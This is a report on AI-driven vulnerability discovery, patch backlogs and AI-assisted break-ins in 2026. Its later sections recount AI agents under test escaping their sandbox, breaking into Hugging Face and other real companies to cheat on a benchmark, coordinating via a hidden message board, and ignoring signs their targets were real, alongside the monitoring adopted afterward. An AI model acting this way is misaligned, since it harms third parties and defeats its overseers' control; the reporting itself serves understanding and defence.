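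Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-31562* (2026), an unsigned entry in a vulnerability database, says that an open model with only three billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, found a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. It also says that the ranking of models changed from task to task, with none best at everything.

The entry gives no method, which matters a great deal because a model can find a flaw much more easily when it is shown the faulty lines and asked what is wrong with them than when it must search thousands of files. A model that flags almost every file as suspicious will also catch the real flaws, but it will raise many false alarms. A fair comparison would give each model the same programs and budget, without hints, and count both the real flaws found and the false alarms.

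Anthropic's own figures partly support the sceptics. Opus 4.6, the older model, found the Firefox flaws but mostly failed to exploit them. In the test on open-source projects, each older model caused at most about 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers, compared with 595 for Mythos. The older models were still clearly useful, although only Mythos reached the highest tier.

Cheaper models can find many of the same flaws, at least with good scaffolding, but there is much less evidence that they can build difficult exploits. If small models that anyone can download are good at finding flaws, AI companies cannot keep that ability from attackers by restricting their best models. The sceptics' argument therefore makes Altman's warning to companies more credible, even though it weakens the claim that Mythos was special.

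### What a count of flaws can show

Altman said that the number of vulnerabilities had shocked him. He could have been counting a model's raw findings, which include duplicates and mistakes; the findings that people had confirmed as real faults; or only the confirmed faults that an attacker could use. Each of these totals can be much smaller than the one before.

Sabin writes that security researchers became sceptical of AI flaw-finding because many AI-generated reports turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms. Anthropic had a perfect record with Firefox, but searches for flaws that are harder to confirm than memory errors would probably produce more false alarms.

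Duplicates inflate the totals further. Wiz and Calif both found the same PHP flaw, so a maintainer could have received two reports of it. Athena removes duplicates and sends reports to maintainers in batches. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reported in June that Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects. Several findings may describe one flaw, and one patch may fix several flaws, so the difference between these figures does not show how many flaws were still open.

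A single mistake can also appear in the records many times. OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026) explains that after the Brotli flaw became public, its researchers showed that two Python packages contained the same faulty decoder. In response, the Python security team issued two new advisories, and GitHub, where many developers keep their code, issued another. Programmers had also copied the decoder into databases, font software and "plenty of things nobody remembers adding". A company that uses many of those products therefore has dozens of repairs to make because of one person's mistake.

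Severity scores are meant to show which flaws matter, but ratings of the same flaw can differ. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates flaws from 0 to 10, based partly on how easily an attacker could reach them and how much damage could follow. Scores of 9 and above are Critical. Cross reports that both PHP flaws scored 9.2. GitHub gave the Brotli flaw the same score, but the Node.js project rated its own advisory High, one level lower. GitHub was rating the flaw in Brotli itself, while Node.js was rating it in one product. According to *Broccoli2Shell* (2026), a website about the flaw, systems are at risk if they unpack Brotli data from strangers. Whether a company's systems do this matters more to it than the label.

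To show that Mythos's severity ratings were reliable, Anthropic had outside experts review 198 of its reports by hand. The experts gave exactly the same rating as Mythos in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, if this holds for the remaining reports, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. However, Anthropic sends its most serious findings to the experts first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

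Outsiders could check very few of these findings in April because Anthropic keeps the details secret until maintainers have had time to release a patch. It did publish digital fingerprints of some unpublished reports. When it releases one of those reports, anyone can compare it with its fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic already had it in April. The fingerprints can't show that a flaw is serious or confirm the total number of findings.

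Even an accurate count of the flaws found would not show how many remain, which a company most needs to know if it hopes to fix them all. Comparing independent searches of the same program would give a rough estimate. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws, and 50 of them are the same. Each team has found half of the other's flaws, which suggests that each has found about half of all the flaws, for a total of about 200. If only five are the same, the estimate rises to 2,000. The true number would probably be higher in both cases, because similar models tend to find and miss the same flaws.

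## Why repairs may fall behind discoveries

Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported on 23 October that Altman had told students at Stanford's business school he no longer thought "we're going to be able to just patch all the bugs". One reason was that models keep improving, so next year's model may find flaws in a program that looks clean today. Another was that most leaders had "somewhat moved on" after the alarm over Claude Mythos in the spring. In his account, organisations patched some flaws without allowing for the models getting better.

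A third reason, which EconoTimes reports from the same talk, is that models could also uncover weaknesses in hardware. A manufacturer can send new software to a million machines overnight, but not new chips. Software can sometimes work around a faulty chip, though this often slows the machine.

Altman gave a fourth reason in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a podcast interview published two days after his Las Vegas appearance. He said that much of the code on the internet had never been reviewed by a model, and that he expected people to find more serious flaws than even the pessimists predicted. He agreed with his interviewer, John Collison, that changing how systems are built would be a longer-lasting solution than fixing existing software.

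These are good reasons to expect many more flaws, but whether people repair them too slowly depends on what happens after someone reports one.

### How a repair reaches a company

Curl is free software that other programs use to move data over the internet. Suppose a researcher finds that an oddly written web address makes curl write data outside its own memory. Suppose also that a payroll supplier has built curl into its product, and a hospital uses that product to pay its staff.

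The researcher first reports the flaw. Under the curl project's policy, serious reports go through the website HackerOne, where only a handful of trusted people can read them. They then triage the report, which means checking that the flaw is real, judging how serious it is and deciding how soon to deal with it. A well-written report of a flaw that doesn't exist can take as long to check as a report of a real flaw.

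Next, a maintainer writes the fix. Changing the faulty line may take minutes, but it takes longer to make sure the change doesn't break the many programs that rely on curl, and to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

The project then puts the fix into a release, usually along with others, and publishes a description of the flaw. Releasing every fix separately would be quicker, but curl's users would have to update more often. The project sometimes releases fixes early. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that it brought its October release forward by a few weeks because of one significant flaw. That release also fixed 21 less serious flaws.

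The hospital is still no safer, because its copy of curl is inside the payroll product. It can take months for the payroll supplier to notice the announcement, realise that its product contains curl, swap in the new version, test the result and release its own update.

Finally, the hospital's IT staff test the update on a copy of the payroll system and then install it on the real one, probably at night. They have reason to be careful, since a bad update could stop everyone's wages, while the flaw might never hurt anyone. Oracle advises its customers to test changes that affect security before making them on live systems.

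### What attackers learn from a patch

Attackers can compare the old version of a program with the new one. If the new version of curl refuses web addresses above a certain length, an attacker knows to send a longer one to anyone still using the old version. So a patch protects the people who install it but temporarily puts everyone else at greater risk.

AI makes it easier to compare software versions, patches and announcements. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined flaws that became public between January and August. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports the group's view that using AI for these comparisons may be more efficient for attackers than using it to look for new zero-days.

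The group gives the example of a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which companies use to manage remote access to their systems. An AI research agent found the flaw, and BeyondTrust's customers learned of it in February. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of the announcement and five more groups within seven. A customer who took a week to test and install the fix was exposed to all six groups.

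Makers can't avoid this by keeping flaws secret. Anyone can watch an open-source project's code change, and Stenberg (2026) notes that information about a curl flaw may be public there several weeks before the project formally announces it. Secrecy can also delay the repair, as it did with the Brotli flaw, and details can leak. *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), citing Amazon's security researchers, reports that details of the PHP flaws got out before the October fix and that attempts to exploit them began four days before the official announcement.

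### The maintainers' backlog

By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that "the flood keeps coming". Stenberg said the reports were long, detailed and much better than they used to be, so the team could not dismiss them. He was working more than ever, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

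Some of this work confirms very few flaws. Stenberg (2026) wrote in a June email, *Daniel's week*, that an engineer from Trail of Bits, which works with OpenAI on open-source security, had spent a week examining curl and listed 22 issues. The curl project had so far confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. In the week before the email, the number of confirmed flaws waiting for the next release had risen from 13 to 18.

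On 26 October, the day before Altman spoke in Las Vegas, curl began asking people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) says that over 90% of the reports in recent years had fallen below the High level. More people can help with repairs when reports are public, but attackers can read them too. The project has evidently decided that its small private team should spend its time on the flaws that could do the most damage.

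Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a figure of 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Maintainers had fixed only 97 of them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
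|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about 100 of these flaws a month, much faster than before. But Anthropic reported about 650 a month, so the number without a known patch roughly tripled.

The figures make the backlog look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and some of those will be false alarms. Maintainers will decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing, and they have had little time to deal with the newest reports. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

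Candidate flaws also wait for review before maintainers hear about them. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidates by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, confirming about 94%. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace. When the list had 23,019 candidates, the security company VulnCheck calculated that working through it would take about 2.4 years at the current pace. Other researchers would find many of the same flaws in the meantime, and VulnCheck worried that attackers would too.

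Suppose people find 1,000 serious flaws a month and maintainers fix 700. The backlog of open flaws grows by 300 a month, so after a year it is 3,600 larger, even though maintainers have fixed 8,400. Raising repairs to 1,000 a month would then stop the growth but leave the extra 3,600 flaws open.

### Published flaws in 2026

Most flaws that become public get a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalogue. The total for 2025 was 48,150, Cornelißen notes. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) gives a February forecast of about 43,757 new entries for 2026 and a revised May forecast of 65,632. By September, experts were projecting 96,000, Greig reports. VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November.

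Some of this growth reflects changes in record-keeping and has little to do with AI or worse software. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploited flaws, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. Gamblin found that almost all of the excess in the first four months of the year came from two organisations that issued far more numbers than before. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) breaks the totals down by the organisation that reported each flaw, which helps separate changes in record-keeping from changes in discovery.

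The security company Trend Micro (2026) reports that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. If the total doubles while the critical share halves, the number of critical flaws stays the same.

By November, though, AI was probably the main cause. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing". VulnCheck traces only 442 of the year's entries, less than half a percent, to Anthropic, so most of the AI-assisted discoveries must come from others.

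### How long companies take to install patches

The most thorough figures on patch installation cover 2025, before most of this surge. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its annual report on data breaches. It looked at flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be exploited, which companies have the most reason to fix. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

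Companies closed flaws about as quickly as before, but they had far more to close. Verizon drew partly on data from the security company Qualys, described in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* on Qualys's blog (Abbasi, 2026). The data count each flaw on each machine as one instance, so a single flaw on 500 laptops makes 500 instances. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it held steady at nine days. (Verizon's 43 days is probably longer because it runs until an organisation has fixed its last affected machine.) But the number of instances of flaws on CISA's list grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years.

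As a result, 35% of instances were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million, had no prospect of being repaired soon. Companies patched 30% more instances before CISA listed the flaw than in the previous year, but these made up a smaller share of the total.

Abbasi concludes that people can't close the gap by working harder and that repairs need automation, which Qualys sells. The figures support at least the first claim, and they also suggest that AI didn't start the problem. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in successful exploitation more on companies falling behind with patches than on attackers using AI, though they expected newer models to make it worse.

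A company can fix nearly all of its serious flaws and still be exposed. Suppose it has 200 to fix, and each has a 1% chance of staying open because someone forgot a server or an update failed. The chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% lowers this only to about 63%. To get it below 10%, the company would have to miss fewer than one flaw in 1,900.

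That calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but in practice they tend to cluster. A server that nobody remembers will miss every patch. Clustering makes it more likely that a company has no open flaws, but a company with a forgotten server may have dozens.

### Oracle's monthly patches

Oracle has shortened one of the steps. On 28 May 2026, it began supplementing its quarterly security patches with smaller monthly updates that fix critical flaws. If critical fixes are ready at random times, the average wait for the next release falls from about six weeks to about two. Oracle says the quarterly updates still include everything in the monthly ones, so customers can keep their old schedule if they accept the longer wait.

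Customers who run their own Oracle databases have to coordinate each update with changes to the operating system and surrounding components. Some will struggle to do this every month. A company that took 43 days, the median Verizon reported, would still be installing one month's patches when the next month's arrived.

### How soon attackers strike

Google's researchers measure the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day by 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The estimate for 2025 is −7 days. The average is negative because attackers exploited many flaws before a patch was available, so faster patching would not have stopped those attacks.

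VulnCheck's figures look much less alarming. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck measures from a different starting point, and a median is less sensitive than an average to a few flaws that attackers exploited long before anyone else knew of them. If the 2026 figure covers only flaws published that year, it will also be too low, because the slower attacks haven't happened yet.

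A company that patches in 43 days would beat the typical attack by VulnCheck's measure, but half of the attacks come sooner than the median, some of them much sooner. The security company CrowdStrike found that when someone had published a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, 88% of the attacks it observed began within 48 hours of its publication. CISA now gives US government agencies three days to make repairs in the most dangerous cases.

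Attackers also ignore most flaws. About 1.4% of the flaws published in 2026, or 1,363 so far, are known to have been used in attacks, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed stable. Google's count is much lower, at 141 between January and August, but it already exceeds the 127 Google counted in all of 2025.

This makes the 87% in the second illustration less frightening. If attackers use 1.4% of flaws, they will use about three of the company's 200. If the company knew which three, its chance of leaving one of them open would be about 3%. It can't know for certain, and attackers probably use serious flaws more often than average ones, but even a rough guess would help a lot.

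The 2025 data show little sign that AI had caused the speed-up by then. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, says the firm does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

### The case that repairs will catch up

One view is that old code contains a finite number of flaws, and a good fix removes one permanently. The surge in discoveries in 2026 would then come mostly from an old backlog, which fits Magouyrk's remark about problems built up over 50 years. It should slow once people have found the worst flaws.

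The case also depends on AI's ability to help with repairs. A model can propose a fix, run the program's tests and try the original exploit against the new version. It can also check new code before release, so an attacker with the same model finds little to exploit. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects code to become "more difficult to exploit than ever" once developers build such checks into their work. But deSouza expects a risky period first, while defenders are still repairing the old software.

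Some software makers have already sped up their repairs. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Growth of this kind would eliminate the backlog in the first illustration. If maintainers start at 700 repairs a month and increase that by 10% each month, while discoveries stay at 1,000, the backlog peaks at about 750 in the fourth month and is gone by the eighth. The result depends on whether repairs grow faster than discoveries, and the record for Anthropic's reports suggests that so far they have not.

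The best evidence that the stock of vulnerabilities is finite comes from curl. In November, an automated scan by Anthropic reported 45 possible vulnerabilities in it. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the accompanying analysis rated one medium and 44 low. People had searched curl intensively all year with several different models, and it apparently had no serious flaws left that this scan could find. That is encouraging, but curl's maintainers are unusually diligent, and they had fixed a significant flaw only the month before. Thousands of less popular programs have had far less attention.

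Altman's first reason is also a reply to the finite-stock argument. A program may contain a fixed number of flaws, but each better model can find some that the last one missed, so new code that passes a check today could fail one next year. If models improve quickly enough, maintainers will keep having more flaws to fix, even if they never add any.

The finite-stock argument also applies better to makers than to their customers. A maker could fix every flaw in its current version while many customers still ran an old one. Known flaws in versions that Oracle no longer supports, for example, stay unfixed until the customer upgrades. The 47 million instances with no repair in sight had a known flaw that other people had managed to fix on their own machines.

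Repairs seem most likely to catch up with discoveries in browsers, cloud services and other software that a well-funded company updates automatically. Altman's pessimism is more convincing for software that passes through several suppliers or that a busy IT department has to install by hand.

### Measurements that would decide between them

The number of published flaws can't settle the question. It rises when defenders search harder, which is good news if they then make the repairs. Four other measurements would say more:

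- How many new serious flaws does each new model find in programs that earlier models have already searched? If the number keeps falling for the same effort, the stock is running out. If each model finds as many as the last, Altman is right that patching can't finish the job.
- How many confirmed serious flaws are waiting for a fix, and for how long? Anthropic's record comes closest to measuring this, and readers can filter it by severity, but it covers only flaws that Anthropic's own models found.
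- How common are serious flaws in code written since developers began checking it with strong models? A much lower rate than in older code would support deSouza's forecast.
- What share of machines still lacks a patch when attackers first use the flaw? This combines the speed of installation with the speed of attack, so it measures the danger to companies most directly.

Companies could be in more danger even if the first three measurements improved, because fixes help only the people who install them. Verizon's and Qualys's 2025 figures give a baseline for installation, and comparing them with the same figures for 2026 would show how companies coped with twice as many published flaws.

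## Break-ins in which AI took part

AI was involved in two kinds of break-in in 2026. Criminals and government hackers used AI models to attack victims they had picked, and models that AI companies were testing broke into outside systems that their developers never meant them to access. The deliberate attacks show what attackers already do with widely available models. The testing incidents, the best known of which involved Hugging Face, suggest what attackers could do with stronger models and fewer safeguards.

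### What criminals and states do with AI

AI companies can see part of what attackers do, because some attackers use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company cut off between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic had reported an early example in autumn 2025, when hackers linked to China used its coding assistant, Claude Code, to attack 30 organisations. Only a handful of those break-ins reportedly succeeded, but 80–90% of the campaign ran without direct human control, according to CircleID. Anthropic now finds this largely automated approach among every type of attacker it has investigated.

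Several of the 2026 cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One suspected affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

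Attackers often got in by ordinary means. Anyone can find a key left inside a public app, and the thief who searched the 1.8 million apps for keys used a standard scanning program. AI mostly added speed and scale. It could make sense of an unfamiliar company's systems, write the programs needed to copy the data, and move on to the next victim while its operator did something else.

A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI agents to keep its malicious software hidden. The agents checked whether security products could detect the software, and rebuilt it whenever a product detected it. Attackers used to spend time and money getting around a new detection rule, but this group could do so automatically. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also used stolen credentials to break into a North African government authority and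 take more than 300,000 national identity records.

AI also let individuals and small groups do work that used to need a large team. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. For a month, the activist ran the whole campaign on other people's API keys, which let a program use an AI model at the key owner's expense. A Chinese-speaking group targeted roughly 50 organisations, and two of its operators were undergraduates. In a month, one of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment.

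Anthropic concludes that attackers still rely on familiar methods (stolen passwords, phishing, and unpatched devices) but now need less labour to use them. This fits most of the cases, though the activist also used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to take over at least four sites. Patching everything and protecting passwords would have stopped many of these attacks, but not the one that used this flaw.

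People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step. None of the hacking involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so these cases are a poor guide to what will happen once models as good as Mythos are easy to get.

Google's investigators traced a similarly fast theft, of thousands of credentials in under six hours, to a system of AI agents, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported on 8 September. The thief, who was probably after money, assembled the system from an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The thief had already used some other weakness to break into an organisation's cloud systems before setting up the agents, which made the later thefts faster.

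Google also found signs that AI had helped someone write an exploit for a zero-day in a tool for managing computer systems. The signs were a severity score that a model had apparently made up and tidy, textbook-style code. According to The Verge Today's *Google ai zero day exploit stopped*, this was the first time Google had found evidence of AI in an attack of this kind. AI may have contributed skill as well as speed, although an expert could have written the same program.

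### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what Asharq Al-Awsat calls the world's biggest cyber heist. The FBI and Binance blame North Korea, which denies it. Firms that trace cryptocurrency payments name a North Korean group called TraderTraitor.

Binance says the hackers got into its employees' computers with a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. They then used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of its systems.

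Only the last of these steps required AI, and that AI belonged to Binance. Fake recruiters tricked people into opening harmful files long before chatbots existed.

The hackers may still have used AI of their own. In 2025, a sanctions monitoring team from 11 United Nations members said that TraderTraitor had obtained ChatGPT and DeepSeek accounts. A YouTuber who claims to have watched North Korean IT workers through hacked cameras says they use AI to write code, rework their CVs and forge documents. Posing convincingly as a recruiter would be an obvious use for the same tools, but it is a guess that the hackers used them this way in the Binance case.

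North Korea also needs AI to save labour less than most attackers do. It picks 150 to 200 children a year to study computing, and some of them become hackers. South Korea's intelligence service estimated in 2024 that about 8,400 people worked in North Korea's cyber operations. The French-speaking activist needed AI to handle 42 targets alone, but a state with thousands of trained staff could have spent months preparing a job-interview trick without it.

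How much Binance's tool helped the hackers depends on what it could access that the employees could not. If it had only the same access as the person using it, the hackers could have done the same things by hand, but more slowly. If it had more, the tool itself gave them a way to reach the money. The size of the theft does not show which was the case, because it depends mainly on how much money Binance held.

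### Hugging Face and OpenAI

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its live infrastructure. The company had caught the intrusion itself, with monitoring that uses a language model to sort serious alerts from routine ones, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then had other AI agents reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It used an openly available model for this because commercial ones had refused the work. Hugging Face still didn't know which model the attacker had used.

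OpenAI did not know that its own models were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on its network led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere on the internet. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

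The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it on 8 July. Two days later, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get further into them.

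They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and took complete control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and keys for other systems, including the company's messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

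The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and they searched Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but some kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how a model got its answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

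### Which models did it

The main actor was a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never meant to release, so accounts that blame GPT-5.6 Sol alone are wrong. The research model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The mistake is understandable because OpenAI (2026) named Sol in its first statement but called the other model only "an even more capable pre-release model".

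Sol agents played a smaller part. One repeated an exploit that the research model's agents had already used, and ran code on another Hugging Face server. Others read private data, and one of them copied some of it into a public dataset. These agents ran with fewer safeguards than the version of Sol that customers use. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls in its ordinary products could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer in the same test.

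Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, a different internal model from the same family gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network, partly by using keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind.

### What AI changed, and what people missed

Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A person who failed that often in a few days would probably have given up or been noticed sooner. The agents also left notes for one another on a service that OpenAI provided for downloading software, so a password found by one was soon available to the rest.

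The agents also showed skill by finding flaws that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew about, which separates this case from most of the criminal ones. But they were helped by people who had left working credentials in public places, and by a customer of the cloud company Modal who had put an unprotected application online, which the agents used as a base. The attack would have been harder without the exposed credentials, but it might still have succeeded because of the unknown flaws.

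OpenAI also missed several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the software-download service. Staff then found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and they rebuilt it.
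- On 7 July, the security tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

The people in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. In its technical report of 26 August, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, it wrote "should have". The stronger wording seems right, since staff had found a serious break-in on their own network before they restarted the tests.

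### The pause and the promised changes

OpenAI withdrew the ExploitGym test on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

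Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber ability.

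In August, OpenAI promised stronger barriers between its experiments and the internet, with more than one layer so that a single failure would not let a model out. It also began to monitor the written reasoning and actions of every model at Sol's level or above whenever that model uses tools in training or tests. If the monitor raises a severe alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

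OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. New rules are meant to clarify who can halt an experiment and who can restart it.

According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitor by studying this incident, so detecting it is a weaker test than catching a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

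METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, published their own investigation of the breach on the same day as OpenAI's report. In late August, Alabama opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

### The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later widened the review to about 481 million records and disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own.

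| Disclosed | Model | What it broke into |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the test's fictional target |
| 30 July | Claude Mythos 5 | A security company, through software that the model had published |
| 30 July | An internal Anthropic research model | One company's internet-facing application |
| 5 August | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | One company |
| September | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems |
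| September | Google's Gemini | Three companies |

Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, was involved in all of these tests. Anthropic and Meta both say that a set-up mistake left their models connected to the internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's case, in which an agent exploited an unknown flaw to get online. The Google break-ins happened in May, months before the company confirmed them, according to an article that Willison (2026) quotes.

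These models needed little skill to get into real companies. Anthropic's models got in with basic techniques, including the use of weak passwords and entry points that required no login. IBM reports that Irregular said the attack in the Meta case was not sophisticated either. However, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Muse Spark changed the victim's internal systems.

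The models were unusually persistent, though. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets before it got into one. Mythos 5 got past a long series of obstacles to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to the security company, which had no connection with the test. Few people would put that much effort into an exercise, but a model can keep trying for little more than the cost of running it.

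The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. A company that can't detect a model breaking in clumsily during a test would probably not detect a careful criminal who exploited the same weakness.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the prompts had told the models that they had no internet access and the models took real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when researchers reran the case with clearer signs that it was not, its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

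The research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the later reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models' output correctly identified the set-up as simulated each time.

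On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the mistaken internet connection doesn't explain every incident.

All of these models were working on hacking tasks without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But a criminal would also give a model a hacking task and try to remove its safeguards, so the tests are closer to a real attack than to normal office work.

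### How much crime involves AI

No reliable figure exists for the share of attacks that involve AI. Anthropic's threat report can't supply one, because the company chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company, and one who uses a stolen API key appears in the records as the key's owner.

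Victims see even less. Hugging Face could tell from thousands of rapid actions in its logs that agents had attacked it, but it learned whose agents they were only when OpenAI came forward. A phishing email contains much less evidence of AI use. Google found clues in an exploit, but a more careful attacker would have removed them. Some victims don't know that anyone has broken in.

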